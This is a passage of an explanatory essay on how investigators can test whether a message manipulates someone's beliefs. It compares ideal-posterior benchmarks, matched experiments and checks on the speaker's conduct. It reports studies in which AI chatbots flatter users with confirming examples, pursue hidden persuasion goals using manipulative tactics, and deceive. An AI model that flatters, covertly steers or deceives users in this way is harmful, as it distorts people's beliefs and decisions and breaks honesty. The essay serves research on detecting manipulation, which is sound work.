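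Dai replied with a difficult case in which an attacker tells his AI assistant to talk with Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps for a very long time, until Christiano adopts some ideology and spreads it to his friends. Every message looks like normal conversation about ethics. Dai guessed that a filter might model what an uncompromised person would naturally say and flag anything unusual. But anyone who changed their mind in an unexpected direction would then look like the victim of an attack, and moral progress would depend on what the filters let through.

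Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects on the reader. He wrote that if idealized deliberation is something an individual does, one can talk about how far a message makes the reader deviate from it, which is the benchmark criterion in outline. But he thought it was probably more accurate to treat it as a collective activity, in which case one person's benchmark would also depend on how other people think.

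Dai asked how an AI could compute the deviation. Christiano answered with a simple case. X is the judgement a person would reach after idealized deliberation, X′ is the judgement she actually reaches, and X″ is her AI's best guess about X after it observes X′. He claimed that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, including that the attacker sent the message, then the message can't move X″ in a direction the attacker could predict.

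Suppose, for example, that the question has a yes-or-no answer and the AI initially considers both ideal answers equally likely. Without the attacker's message, the person gives the ideal answer 90 per cent of the time, whether that is yes or no. After the message, she says yes 95 per cent of the time if the ideal answer is yes, and 75 per cent of the time if it is no. Overall, the message raises her probability of saying yes from 50 to 85 per cent.

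The AI takes this into account, so if she says yes, its probability that the ideal answer is yes becomes 0.95/(0.95 + 0.75) = 0.56. If she says no, it becomes 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25) = 0.17. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the average is 0.85 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.17, which is still 0.50. The attacker has changed what she says without changing the AI's average estimate, but he has made her answer much less informative. Without his message, a yes would have raised the estimate to 0.90.

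The AI can do this only because the example supplies the figures of 95 and 75 per cent, which relate her answers to her ideal judgement. Christiano listed several complications that arise in reality, beginning with "We don't have any definition of the real idealized deliberative process". If the process has a definite result, an AI can still estimate that result without being able to compute it. But if a person has no ideal judgement, or has several, there is no fact about how often her answers match an ideal judgement.

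Christiano also argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. An attacker who generates many messages and picks the most effective has to predict their effects, and an equally capable defender could make the same predictions. But Christiano accepted that the defender can be at a disadvantage. If the attacker picks the most persuasive of several natural replies, the defender sees only the one he picked. She may be unable to tell whether the conversation keeps moving towards a conclusion because he is selecting replies or because there are good reasons for the conclusion.

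Dai worried most about attacks that use false philosophical claims. The person and her AI might both miss the error unless they already knew which kinds of reasoning lead to philosophical truth. Philosophical questions are also the ones on which a person's ideal posterior is least likely to be settled, since she may have to form new concepts to answer them.

### Kosoy's model of rare manipulation

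An earlier proposal assumes that human reasoning does converge, except under unusual interference. It comes from a discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *abstract model of human bias*, which treats a person as an algorithm. An AI describes two outcomes to her and asks which is better. Armstrong assumes that the AI can manipulate her answer by choosing among logically equivalent descriptions, such as a paragraph and a ten-volume encyclopedia. It can also change her values over time, even with true and honest information. He concludes that, without further assumptions, it is meaningless to say that she has preferences. To address this, he suggests giving the AI examples of interactions that people agree are fair and examples of unfair ones.

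Vanessa Kosoy suggested using the idea that manipulation takes a lot of optimization, so a description chosen at random is unlikely to be manipulative. One objection was that people reason badly even when nobody manipulates them. Kosoy agreed, but proposed that their reasoning might still converge to something accurate in the long run unless they encounter a kind of destructive manipulation that rarely happens by chance.

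In the formal version, which Kosoy called simplistic, a human and a robot play a game together. The robot assumes that the human's average performance approaches the best possible, provided that the robot avoids a set S of manipulative action sequences. If the robot has n possible actions and |x| is the length of a sequence x, the set must satisfy

Σ n^(−|x|) < ε

where the sum runs over every sequence in S. A robot that acts at random produces any particular sequence of length |x| with probability n^(−|x|), so ε limits its chance of manipulating someone by accident. With ten possible actions and ε = 0.001, fewer than 1,000 of the million six-step sequences can be manipulative, and no sequence of three steps or fewer can be.

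The model has the advantage that nobody needs to know in advance where the human's reasoning will end up. But it assumes, without showing, that people converge. The urn reasoner, whose random early thoughts permanently change her long-run belief, would violate this assumption even if nobody manipulated her. Kosoy's human also improves as she gains experience in the game, whereas an ideal posterior is supposed to result from more thought about the same evidence.

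The limit on S may also be too weak to be useful. Suppose each of the robot's actions is typing one letter. Nearly all random strings of letters are gibberish, so S could include every intelligible sentence of fifty letters or more and still satisfy the limit for any reasonable ε. The model would then guarantee convergence only if the robot never typed such a sentence. Excluding such a set would require a separate reason to think that most ordinary conversation is harmless, which is close to Armstrong's approach of starting with examples.

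### One message with two verdicts

Even when a person's reasoning converges, the test's verdict can depend on how one extends that reasoning. The woman in the earlier example finds B more plausible, although A comes to mind more easily. Averaged over many pairs of draws, her belief in A is 0.846. Her long-run belief in A is 0.692 if she counts duplicates and 0.200 if she drops them. A friend then mentions B. The woman takes the remark somewhat seriously, and her belief in A falls to 0.45.

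| Ideal posterior for A | Distance before | Distance after | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 (dropping duplicates) | 0.646 | 0.250 | −0.396 |
| 0.692 (counting duplicates) | 0.154 | 0.242 | +0.088 |

If her ideal is 0.200, the friend helped her by moving her belief about 0.40 closer to it. If it is 0.692, he harmed her by moving her belief about 0.09 further away. The midpoint between her two beliefs is 0.648, so the test clears him if her ideal is below that figure and counts against him if it is above. Measuring distance by odds doesn't change either verdict.

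The second verdict becomes harsher if she listens to him more carefully. Had she compared the two explanations directly and moved all the way to 0.200, the harm would have been 0.34. This is odd, because he only mentioned an explanation that she considers four times as plausible as the one she had in mind. That is a good reason to prefer the first benchmark for her, but that benchmark assumes that counting duplicates is a mistake, and her past answers may not show whether it is. If someone accused the friend of manipulation, the two sides could therefore disagree about D even if they agreed about everything that had happened.

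### Whose state to idealize

The formula uses the same b* for both distances, but a message may change the person whose reasoning the investigator is extending. The investigator must then decide whether to idealize her as she was before the message or after it.

In the urn example, the sign of D depends on whether one idealizes the reasoner before or after the suggestion. An urn reasoner has no single long-run belief, so let b* be the average over many runs. With one ball of each kind at the start, a suggestion that adds an A ball raises both her present belief in A and this average from 1/2 to 2/3. If one idealizes her as she was before the suggestion, b* is 1/2 and D is +0.17. If one idealizes her as she is afterwards, b* is 2/3 and D is −0.17. The second benchmark includes the suggestion's effect, so her distance from it falls to zero and the speaker appears to have brought her closer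 to the ideal.

The same problem arises for the AI in Armstrong's model, which can change a person's values as well as her answers. If it judges its influence by what she would conclude after the change, it can always get a good result by making the change thorough enough.

The test penalises some legitimate teaching if it always idealizes the person as she was before the message, although that would be the simplest rule. The gardener had never heard of the tomato virus before her neighbour told her about it. If she could not have formed the hypothesis before then, the benchmark gives the virus a probability of zero, and any belief in it counts as harm, even if the virus is killing her plants.

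A better rule keeps the person's earlier prior and dispositions but adds any evidence in the message. This works well for the baker and her expired yeast, because she already had a prior for dead yeast. It doesn't work for the gardener, who had no prior for the virus to combine with the neighbour's evidence. The rule also requires the investigator to separate the evidence in a message from the message's other effects on the reader. A leaflet with a colour photograph of infected leaves gives the gardener evidence about what the disease looks like, but the photograph may also make her take the virus more seriously than a plain description would.

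The investigator must also decide which earlier state of the reasoner to idealize. Suppose a speaker makes five suggestions to the urn reasoner, each adding an A ball, which raises the reasoner's belief in A from 1/2 to 6/7. The reasoner's sister then argues for B and adds five B balls, which returns the belief to 1/2. If the investigator idealizes the reasoner as she was just before her sister spoke, b* is 6/7, and the sister has harmed her by 0.36. If the investigator idealizes her as she was before the first suggestion, b* is 1/2, and the sister has helped her by the same amount.

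The investigator can reasonably assess what a speaker did by starting from the reasoner's state just before that speaker's first message. But this method would still count against the sister, whose first message came after the campaign. To give her credit, he must start from an earlier state, and he needs a reason for choosing it, since other people had influenced the reasoner before then too.

### A task with a known answer

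The criterion is easier to apply when an experimenter chooses the hypotheses and controls the evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied how a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with people at the expense of the truth, affects their beliefs. They first analysed a mathematical model in which a user who has seen some evidence picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot replies with an example from the real world, while a sycophantic one replies with an example of what the user would expect to see if her hypothesis were true. She treats the example as ordinary evidence and updates by Bayes' rule.

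Suppose a user is trying to find the rule behind some sequences of numbers. She gives probability 0.7 to "even numbers that rise by two" and 0.3 to "any even numbers". The first rule always produces sequences that rise by two, and the second does so a tenth of the time. If she tells a sycophantic chatbot that she believes the first rule, it shows her a sequence that rises by two, and her probability for that rule increases to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.03) ≈ 0.96. After three such examples, it is above 0.999, although the chatbot has given her no information about which rule is correct.

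Across many users, however, the average belief doesn't change. With probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, a user sees a sequence that rises by two, and her belief in the first hypothesis becomes 0.96. Otherwise she rules that hypothesis out. The average is 0.73 × 0.96 + 0.27 × 0, or 0.70. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general, because the chatbot's examples occur exactly as often as the users expect. An investigator who applied the criterion to the average belief would therefore find no harm, so he has to calculate D for each user before averaging.

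The researchers tested the idea with 557 people, using a modified version of Peter Wason's 1960 task. Everyone first saw the sequence 2-4-6. Over three rounds, they guessed the rule behind it, rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right, and received new sequences from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The correct rule was that all three numbers are even. One group got sequences that fitted their hypothesis, such as 8-10-12 for someone who guessed that the numbers increase by two. A second group got sequences that contradicted it, such as 2-8-14, and a third got random even numbers. For a fourth group, the chatbot had no instructions about how to choose sequences.

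| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradicting the person's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming the person's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by the default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to validate people's thinking enthusiastically but gave it no instructions on choosing sequences, and 11.8 per cent of participants found the rule. The difference between random sequences and the default chatbot is large and would be hard to explain by chance. The difference between confirming and contradicting sequences is less clear for discovery (p = .143) but large for confidence. The confidence figures for the random group may be somewhat unrepresentative, because 16 per cent of that group gave no final rating, compared with 2 per cent of the confirming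 group.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaved like the one they told to confirm people's hypotheses. The two groups had similar results, but the equivalence test for discovery rates allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is wide when only 5.9 per cent of the default group found the rule.

The researchers didn't calculate an ideal posterior for each person, and people rated whichever rule they believed at the time, which could change between rounds. Still, in some cases we can tell whether a message moved someone toward her ideal posterior without knowing her prior. Once someone has seen 2-8-14, her ideal posterior for "increases by two" is zero, because that rule can't produce the sequence. A message that then lowers her confidence in the rule brings her closer to the ideal. After 8-10-12, both rules remain possible, so her ideal posterior depends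 on how plausible she found each rule before seeing the sequence.

Her ideal posterior also depends on what she assumes about the chatbot. In the illustration, the user who moves from 0.7 to 0.96 has applied Bayes' rule correctly to the evidence as she understands it. More computation wouldn't change her answer, because her mistake is to assume that the examples come from the real world. Under her own likelihoods, her ideal posterior after the message is 0.96, and the sycophant has brought her to it. Under the correct account of how the chatbot picks examples, the example tells her nothing and her ideal posterior stays at 0.7, so D is +0.26. The criterion therefore detects this kind of influence only if the investigator corrects the person's assumptions about her source. In an experiment, he can do so because he wrote the chatbot's instructions.

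### Benchmarks that rest on an assumed prior

An experimenter who controls the evidence still does not know the prior, and often has to assume part of it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI answered correctly 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time on the three tasks. After each of the ten trials in a task, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

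To compare these estimates with Bayes' rule, the researchers gave each person a Beta prior, described by its mean p₀ and its strength S. The strength is the number of imaginary past trials that the prior is worth. After c correct answers and f incorrect ones, the ideal estimate is

(S p₀ + c)/(S + c + f)

Suppose someone starts with a mean of 0.5 and sees an AI give eight correct answers and two incorrect ones. If S = 10, her ideal estimate is (5 + 8)/20 = 0.65. If S = 2, it is (1 + 8)/12 = 0.75. If she reports 0.70, she has overreacted in the first case and underreacted in the second. Suppose a colleague then reminds her of the AI's two mistakes, and she lowers her estimate to 0.65. The reminder helps her by 0.05 if S = 10 and harms her by 0.05 if S = 2.

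The researchers tried to measure S before each task by asking people what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were incorrect. Under the formula, these two beliefs should differ by 1/(S + 1). Beliefs of 0.55 and 0.45 imply that S = 9, while 0.67 and 0.33 imply that S is about 2. This method is sensible because it uses the person's own dispositions to determine her prior. But some people reported beliefs that no such prior could produce, for example by expecting to trust the AI less after a correct answer.

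Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the data and reported how often this method worked. Each person did three tasks, which gives 720 cases. In 440 of them, the benchmark used a strength estimated from the person's answers. In another 216 (30 per cent), the researchers assumed that S = 10, so part of the ideal posterior came from them and not from the person. They left the remaining 64 out of the analyses that needed a benchmark.

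This assumption makes little difference to the study's main result, that people on average changed their estimates by about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. The ratio was 0.47 when the researchers assumed a strength of 5 in the doubtful cases, 0.49 when they assumed 10 or 20, and 0.52 when they used only the cases that passed their strictest checks. But a test for manipulation has to judge individual people, and the choice of S can reverse its conclusion about them.

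The benchmark also assumes that people should start afresh with each task. A person whose final estimate on one task was ten points higher began the next task with an estimate about three points higher, and the researchers treat this as a departure from rationality. But the same AI was doing all three tasks, and a person could reasonably think that a system that does well at one is more likely to do well at another. If her prior includes that belief, Bayes' rule requires her to carry over some of her earlier estimate. The tasks' accuracies were unrelated by design, but participants had no way of knowing that at the start.

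The reanalysis also raises a difficulty in measuring b₀ and b₁. People didn't change their reported estimate in 67.3 per cent of trials. Among the remaining trials, the ratio of the reported change to the Bayesian change was 0.95, compared with 0.49 across all trials. The researchers warn against concluding from the higher ratio that people are nearly perfect Bayesians whenever they update, because it excludes every trial with an unchanged report. An unchanged report may mean that the person's belief stayed the same, or that it moved too little for them to bother adjusting their answer. A message could therefore shift someone's belief by a few points without changing their report, and an investigator would record a D of zero.

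The list of hypotheses can also depend partly on the researcher's choices. In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2023) showed people a few "alien figures" built from simple shapes and asked which other figures belonged to the same category. Their model uses a grammar that can generate infinitely many categories, such as all figures that contain a particular shape or all figures made by joining two copies of one shape. Since they couldn't sum over all of these, the researchers ran three Markov chains of 100,000 steps for each set of examples and kept the 200 best hypotheses found, which gave 5,254 different hypotheses in total. They then rescaled the probabilities so that those on the list summed to 1.

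This is a reasonable approximation if the list contains nearly all of the posterior probability. If the missing hypotheses held 5 per cent of it, no probability calculated from the list would be wrong by more than 0.05. The model's predictions also had an average correlation of 0.90 with people's judgements. But any hypothesis outside the list gets a probability of zero. If someone pointed out such a hypothesis to a participant and she came to believe it, this would count against the speaker under the criterion, as it did when the neighbour mentioned the virus.

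The prior in this model isn't independent of people's answers either. Zhou and colleagues gave the grammar's options equal probabilities when they built the list, then adjusted those probabilities to fit the participants' judgements. They found, for example, that people almost always expected a category to include rotated copies of its members. This is a good way to learn what people assume about categories, but if a speaker had persuaded all the participants to ignore rotation just before the experiment, the fitted prior would include his influence, and a test that used it as a benchmark would not count that influence as manipulation.

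## Testing for manipulation without a unique ideal posterior

An investigator who cannot name one ideal posterior for a person can still test for manipulation. Some tests keep a benchmark but loosen it or make it public. Others compare groups of people, check whether an influence survives further thought, or examine how the speaker produced it.

### Using every admissible ideal

The woman who finds B more plausible but thinks of A more easily has a long-run belief in A of 0.20 if she drops duplicates and 0.69 if she counts them. An investigator who has no grounds for choosing between these figures can accept any belief from 0.20 to 0.69, such as 0.45, and flag only beliefs outside that range, such as 0.10.

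Two ideas from philosophy support this approach. Theories of imprecise probability represent an opinion as a set of probability functions, so a person's belief can lie between 0.20 and 0.69 without being more exact. Supervaluationism, a theory of vague language, counts a sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague terms precise. On that view, "the message harmed her" is true only if D, the change in her distance from the ideal, is positive for every admissible ideal.

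The supervaluationist version works better because it takes into account how a belief moved as well as where it ended up. If a message lowers the woman's belief from 0.95 to 0.80, her belief is still outside the range but closer to every ideal in it. The investigator only has to check the two ends of the range, because if both lie on the same side of the midpoint between her old and new beliefs, so does the rest of the range.

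| Belief before | Belief after | Midpoint | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Harmed on every ideal |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.875 | Helped on every ideal |
| 0.846 | 0.45 | 0.648 | None |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.445 | None |

The third row is the friend's remark, on which the benchmark criterion gave opposite verdicts. The last row shows that a cautious test lets a persuader move the woman across the whole 0.49 between the two ideals, and back again whenever he likes, without being caught. The upward move raises her odds on A ninefold, from 1:4 to 9:4, which is enough to reverse many decisions.

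The range matters less when the evidence is strong. If a message contains evidence, the investigator updates every ideal on it. Evidence that is twice as probable under A as under B moves the range to between 0.33 and 0.82, which is about as wide as before. Evidence that is a hundred times as probable under A moves it to between 0.96 and 0.996. A speaker who then talks her out of A has harmed her by the standard of every ideal in the range.

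The gardener who had never heard of the tomato virus is a much harder case. Two choices of prior put her posterior for the virus at 0.26 and 0.76, and nothing about her rules out more extreme choices. The investigator needs to know less about her than the benchmark criterion requires, but he still has to decide which priors and extension rules are defensible for her. If he admits them all, the range covers almost every possible posterior, and even a leaflet that frightens her into buying a useless spray will pass the test.

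### Declaring a benchmark in advance

A public body could instead publish a model of the question, with its hypotheses, priors and likelihoods, and use the resulting posterior as the standard for everyone. Suppose a health authority does this for a screening test. One per cent of people have the disease, the test detects 90 per cent of cases, and it gives a false alarm for 9 per cent of healthy people. After a positive result, the probability of disease is

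0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.09

If a private clinic's sales talk raises a patient's estimate from 0.20 to 0.60, D is 0.51 − 0.11 = +0.40. Anyone can check the calculation, and the clinic could have done it beforehand. The investigator needs the patient's two estimates but not her prior.

For some patients, that is a mistake. Suppose another woman's mother and sister both had the disease, so a prior of 10 per cent is reasonable for her. After a positive result, her own posterior is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.081) = 0.53. A doctor who raises her estimate from 0.09 to 0.50 brings her close to what her evidence supports, but the declared model gives a D of +0.41. The authority can add family history to the model, but some patients will always know something that it omits. A declared benchmark therefore measures how far an estimate departs from the model, which may differ from how far it departs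 from the person's own ideal.

The authority also has to choose a prior. If it had put the prevalence at 5 per cent, the standard would have been 0.34 instead of 0.09. Publishing the model in advance at least forces the authority to choose before it knows which speakers will fail the test. This arrangement is fair for screening tests, loans and insurance, where good statistics exist. On a disputed political or philosophical question, whoever wrote the model would be deciding what everyone else ought to believe.

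### Comparing matched groups

A randomised experiment doesn't need an ideal posterior. The investigator gives some people the message and others neutral information that takes the same time and effort, then compares the two groups' beliefs. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their priors, in what comes to mind and in how they treat repeated thoughts, so the investigator doesn't have to measure any of these.

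Matching the time is important because a sampling reasoner's belief can change just from thinking longer. Suppose ten minutes with a financial adviser lowers people's confidence in a fund by ten points, and ten minutes with a neutral leaflet does the same. Someone who only compared beliefs before and after the meeting would wrongly attribute the drop to the adviser. Comparing the adviser with the leaflet shows that he made no difference.

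But the comparison measures every kind of influence, including honest evidence. A neighbour who truthfully tells bakers that their yeast has expired will move their beliefs much further than a leaflet about the history of flour will. Averages can also hide an effect, as in the model of the sycophantic chatbot, so the investigator should also compare the spread of beliefs.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments of roughly this form, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third read a set of cards. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, an AI model with a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers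 told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and not to deceive or invent misinformation with the other half.

For people who began neutral or already leaned towards the favoured option, the researchers counted how many moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale:

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
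| Public policy | 46.8% | 55.1% | 56.2% |
| Finance | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| Health | 57.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of such a shift after talking to the AI by the odds after reading the cards. For the AI told to manipulate, the ratio is 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health. This AI strengthened more people's views in health than in finance, but its odds ratio was lower in health, largely because the cards were far more persuasive there. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may be because the health cards looked like focus group reviews. Among people who began on the other side, the odds ratios for switching were 2.10 in public policy, 3.44 in finance and 1.42 in health.

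Like the AI, the cards favoured one option, so the study shows how much more a one-sided conversation moves people than one-sided reading does. Reading six cards probably also takes a different amount of time and thought than holding a conversation, which could account for part of the gap. A balanced conversation of the same length would be a better comparison for detecting manipulation.

There may be no uniquely correct baseline, however. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses attempts to compare how users change under a recommender system, such as the one that selects posts on a social network, with how they would have changed without it. "Without it" could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's system or no platform at all, and each could lead to a different estimate of the system's influence.

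Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether more manipulation produced more influence. In the conversations about public policy, they used a language model to check the AI's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. The model detected at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when the AI was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the AI's effect on beliefs or behaviour did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Across conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and attacks on an out-group with more.

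These correlations are hard to interpret, because an AI may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting it. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence, since the researchers assigned people to them at random. But the odds ratios for switching sides on a policy were 2.10 (confidence interval 1.64 to 2.69) and 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35), so the extra tactics could still have had a moderate effect. The judge was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent on a set of difficult ones. The results do show that an investigator can't use a count of a system's tactics to estimate how much it influences people.

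To separate the effect of honest evidence from the effect of how a speaker delivers it, an investigator can add a third group that receives the same facts stated plainly. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) comes close to this design. In its first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI. Their belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale when the AI tried to persuade them with evidence, by 11.6 when it was told to inform and not to persuade, and by only 3.8 when it had to persuade without facts or arguments.

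The facts therefore seem to account for most of the effect. But the test could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points between versions, which is more than half of the whole effect. Even the AI that avoided arguments also told people that their theory was false, which some of them may reasonably have taken as evidence. An investigator who found that most of the effect remained without the facts would have good reason to look more closely at the speaker.

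### Checking whether the effect fades

For people who sample from a fixed posterior, the effect of a starting point fades with further thought, while the effect of evidence lasts. An investigator can use this to divide an influence into two parts. Suppose a leaflet with a vivid photograph and a little evidence raises belief by 20 points after one minute of thought and by 8.75 points after four minutes, compared with no leaflet. If the passing part shrinks in proportion to time, the effect after t minutes is

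e + s/t

where e is the lasting part and s is the passing part at one minute. The two measurements give e + s = 20 and e + s/4 = 8.75, so s = 15 and e = 5. Three quarters of the initial effect would have disappeared with enough thought. The investigator has to assume how quickly the influence fades, but he doesn't need to know what anyone's belief will finally be.

The test suits high-pressure selling. If buyers who sign at once under pressure often cancel after a week without it, and buyers who heard a plain description rarely cancel, the pressure probably had an effect that the buyers' own reasoning did not support. The seller isn't excused because the effect fades, since a buyer who cannot cancel is still bound by the contract she signed under pressure.

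A lasting effect is much harder to interpret, because the effects of good arguments also last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with people against a conspiracy theory they believed, for an average of 8.4 minutes. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than among people who discussed an unrelated topic in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. The estimated change over the two months was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval of about 2.3 points either way.

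A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's claims as true, 0.8 per cent as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues corrected the study's data and reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. They still report a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months.

An investigator who took permanence as a sign of manipulation would condemn these conversations, but one who took it as a sign of honesty would clear a liar whose victim never discovers the lie. Lies, evidence and path dependence can all contribute to e in the formula.

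Participants may also have hardly thought about their theory during the two months, or they may have remembered and repeated the answer they gave after the conversation. A stricter test would ask people to reconsider the question for a measured time with the arguments in front of them. It could also follow up people who spoke to the AI that avoided facts. If the 3.8-point effect in that group faded with thought while the effect of the factual conversations remained, there would be much better reason to think the two influences worked differently.

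### Examining how the speaker did it

Other tests look at the speaker's conduct. Carroll and colleagues describe four features that definitions of manipulation by AI systems draw on:

- Incentive: changing the person would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
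- Harm: the influence is bad for the person.

An investigator can look for an incentive by drawing a causal diagram of how the developer trains the system. An incentive exists if a path runs from the system's actions, through the user's beliefs or preferences, to its reward. A recommender system rewarded for keeping people on a website has such a path, but so does a tutoring program rewarded when pupils get better at mathematics, which has to try to change what pupils believe to be useful.

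Showing intent requires evidence that the system reliably acts on its incentive. One test is to change how its actions affect people and see whether it adapts. If a chatbot switches to false deadlines when flattery stops working on a customer, and makes similar switches in other situations, it appears to be planning. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark covering fifteen manipulation strategies, also compares a model's written reasoning with what it tells the user. For example, it counts a reply as "doubling down" if the user has pointed out an error and the model plans not to compromise, then refuses to admit any limitation. This comparison can be good evidence of a plan if the written reasoning reflects what actually produces the reply.

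Lawyers may need a way to assign intent when no such record exists. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers inferring it from the designers' or user's aims, the product's purpose, or foreseeable effects. The last option would help hold a company responsible, but it is closer to negligence than to intent.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a purely behavioural approach to deception. It adopts a definition by Ward and colleagues on which the target must accept a false claim and the deceiver must not act as though the claim were true. Accepting a claim means acting as though one were certain of it. Suppose a dealer convinces a buyer that a car's brakes are sound, but the brakes are faulty and the dealer refuses to drive the car himself. The investigator needs to know the state of the brakes and how both people behave, but not what the buyer would conclude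 with unlimited thought.

The definition doesn't cover true statements that mislead. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone tells a traveller about real plane crashes to stop her from boarding a plane. True statements can improve every belief they affect and still lead to a worse decision. Suppose a shopper expects laptop A to last ten years and laptop B to last eight, when the true figures are five and four. The seller of B proves to her that A lasts only five years. Her belief about A is now correct and her belief about B is unchanged, but she buys B, the worse laptop. A benchmark that measures the accuracy of beliefs would score the seller as helpful. An investigator who asked why he corrected only one of the two figures would be more suspicious.

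Many definitions of manipulation centre on concealment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from her, and uses changes in belief to evaluate an interface that exposes manipulative tactics. Asking people whether they noticed an influence is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system or agree with whatever the question suggests. A better test is to tell a random half of them the speaker's aim in advance. Costello and colleagues did this in *Just the Facts*, and belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by 9.1 points among those told, compared with 10.9 among those not told. The difference was too small for the experiment to detect, so most of the effect probably did not depend on hiding the aim.

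An influence can also keep working after it is disclosed and still be manipulative. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of guilt trips. A father who tells his son that leaving home would break his mother's heart may not be hiding anything. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who is aware of an influence has been persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she does not. The son fits neither description well. He may resent the pressure as he gives in, but he still has other acceptable choices, whereas coercion as they describe it would leave him only one.

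To identify harm, we have to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened, which raises the same question about baselines as a matched experiment. We also have to judge which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they would like to be influenced, for example how much time they want to spend on a social network next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of any change. The earlier answer is more useful, because an influence that changes people's values can also make them approve of the change.

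### Whether bypassing reason needs an ideal reasoner

Manipulation is also commonly defined as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, say that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's rational scrutiny. If that means unlimited scrutiny, the definition depends on her ideal posterior and has all the same problems. If it means an afternoon's scrutiny, an investigator can let people think for an afternoon and see what they conclude.

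One could try to test for manipulation without choosing an amount of scrutiny by checking whether a belief moved further than the evidence warrants. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of A against B by the same likelihood ratio whatever the prior odds were. This ratio is the probability of the evidence under A divided by its probability under B. If a seller would invent a deadline whether his product was good or bad, the deadline has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's opinion of the product. If someone's opinion does change, something other than evidence must have changed it.

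Unfortunately, under this rule the friend who mentioned explanation B is also at fault, because his remark changed the woman's belief without giving her any evidence. Treating every such change as a fault makes sense only if she had finished thinking before he spoke, so the rule still assumes an ideal reasoner.

Graphic warnings about smoking raise the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues observe that such warnings may give no new information but do not seem clearly manipulative. If a smoker knows the risks but rarely thinks about them, a picture of diseased lungs may help her act on what she already believes. The same picture may make a smoker who constantly thinks about the risks overestimate them.

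On a more modest reading, the test is how the influence affected the person's ability to reason. The friend gave the woman a second explanation to consider, while the false deadline left the buyer less time to compare products. An investigator can check whether someone had time to think, could ask questions, had access to the main alternatives and could explain them afterwards. These checks rely on some norms of good reasoning, such as considering alternatives, but they don't assume that the reasoning leads to any particular belief. They will miss a subtle philosophical argument with a false premise, because the victim may study it for weeks, ask all her questions and still accept it.

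### Choosing a test

A company can test a chatbot before release with a matched experiment on three groups. One group talks to the chatbot, one has a balanced conversation of the same length, and one receives the chatbot's facts in plain form. The company should run the experiment in the countries and on the subjects where people will use the chatbot, since Akbulut and colleagues found that results varied across both. It should also record the chatbot's tactics, because lying to people or threatening them is wrong even when it doesn't work.

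For a screening test or a loan, a declared benchmark is cheaper and easier to enforce. The regulator should let the speaker show that a customer had relevant information that the model left out. When people decide quickly under pressure, it makes more sense to measure how many change their minds after a pause and to give them a right to cancel in the meantime.

An individual complaint is harder to assess because it has no control group and usually nobody recorded what the person believed beforehand. If the evidence on the question is strong, a range of admissible ideals may still be enough to decide the complaint. Otherwise, the best evidence of manipulation is likely to be the speaker's instructions, his messages to other people and the facts he chose to leave out.

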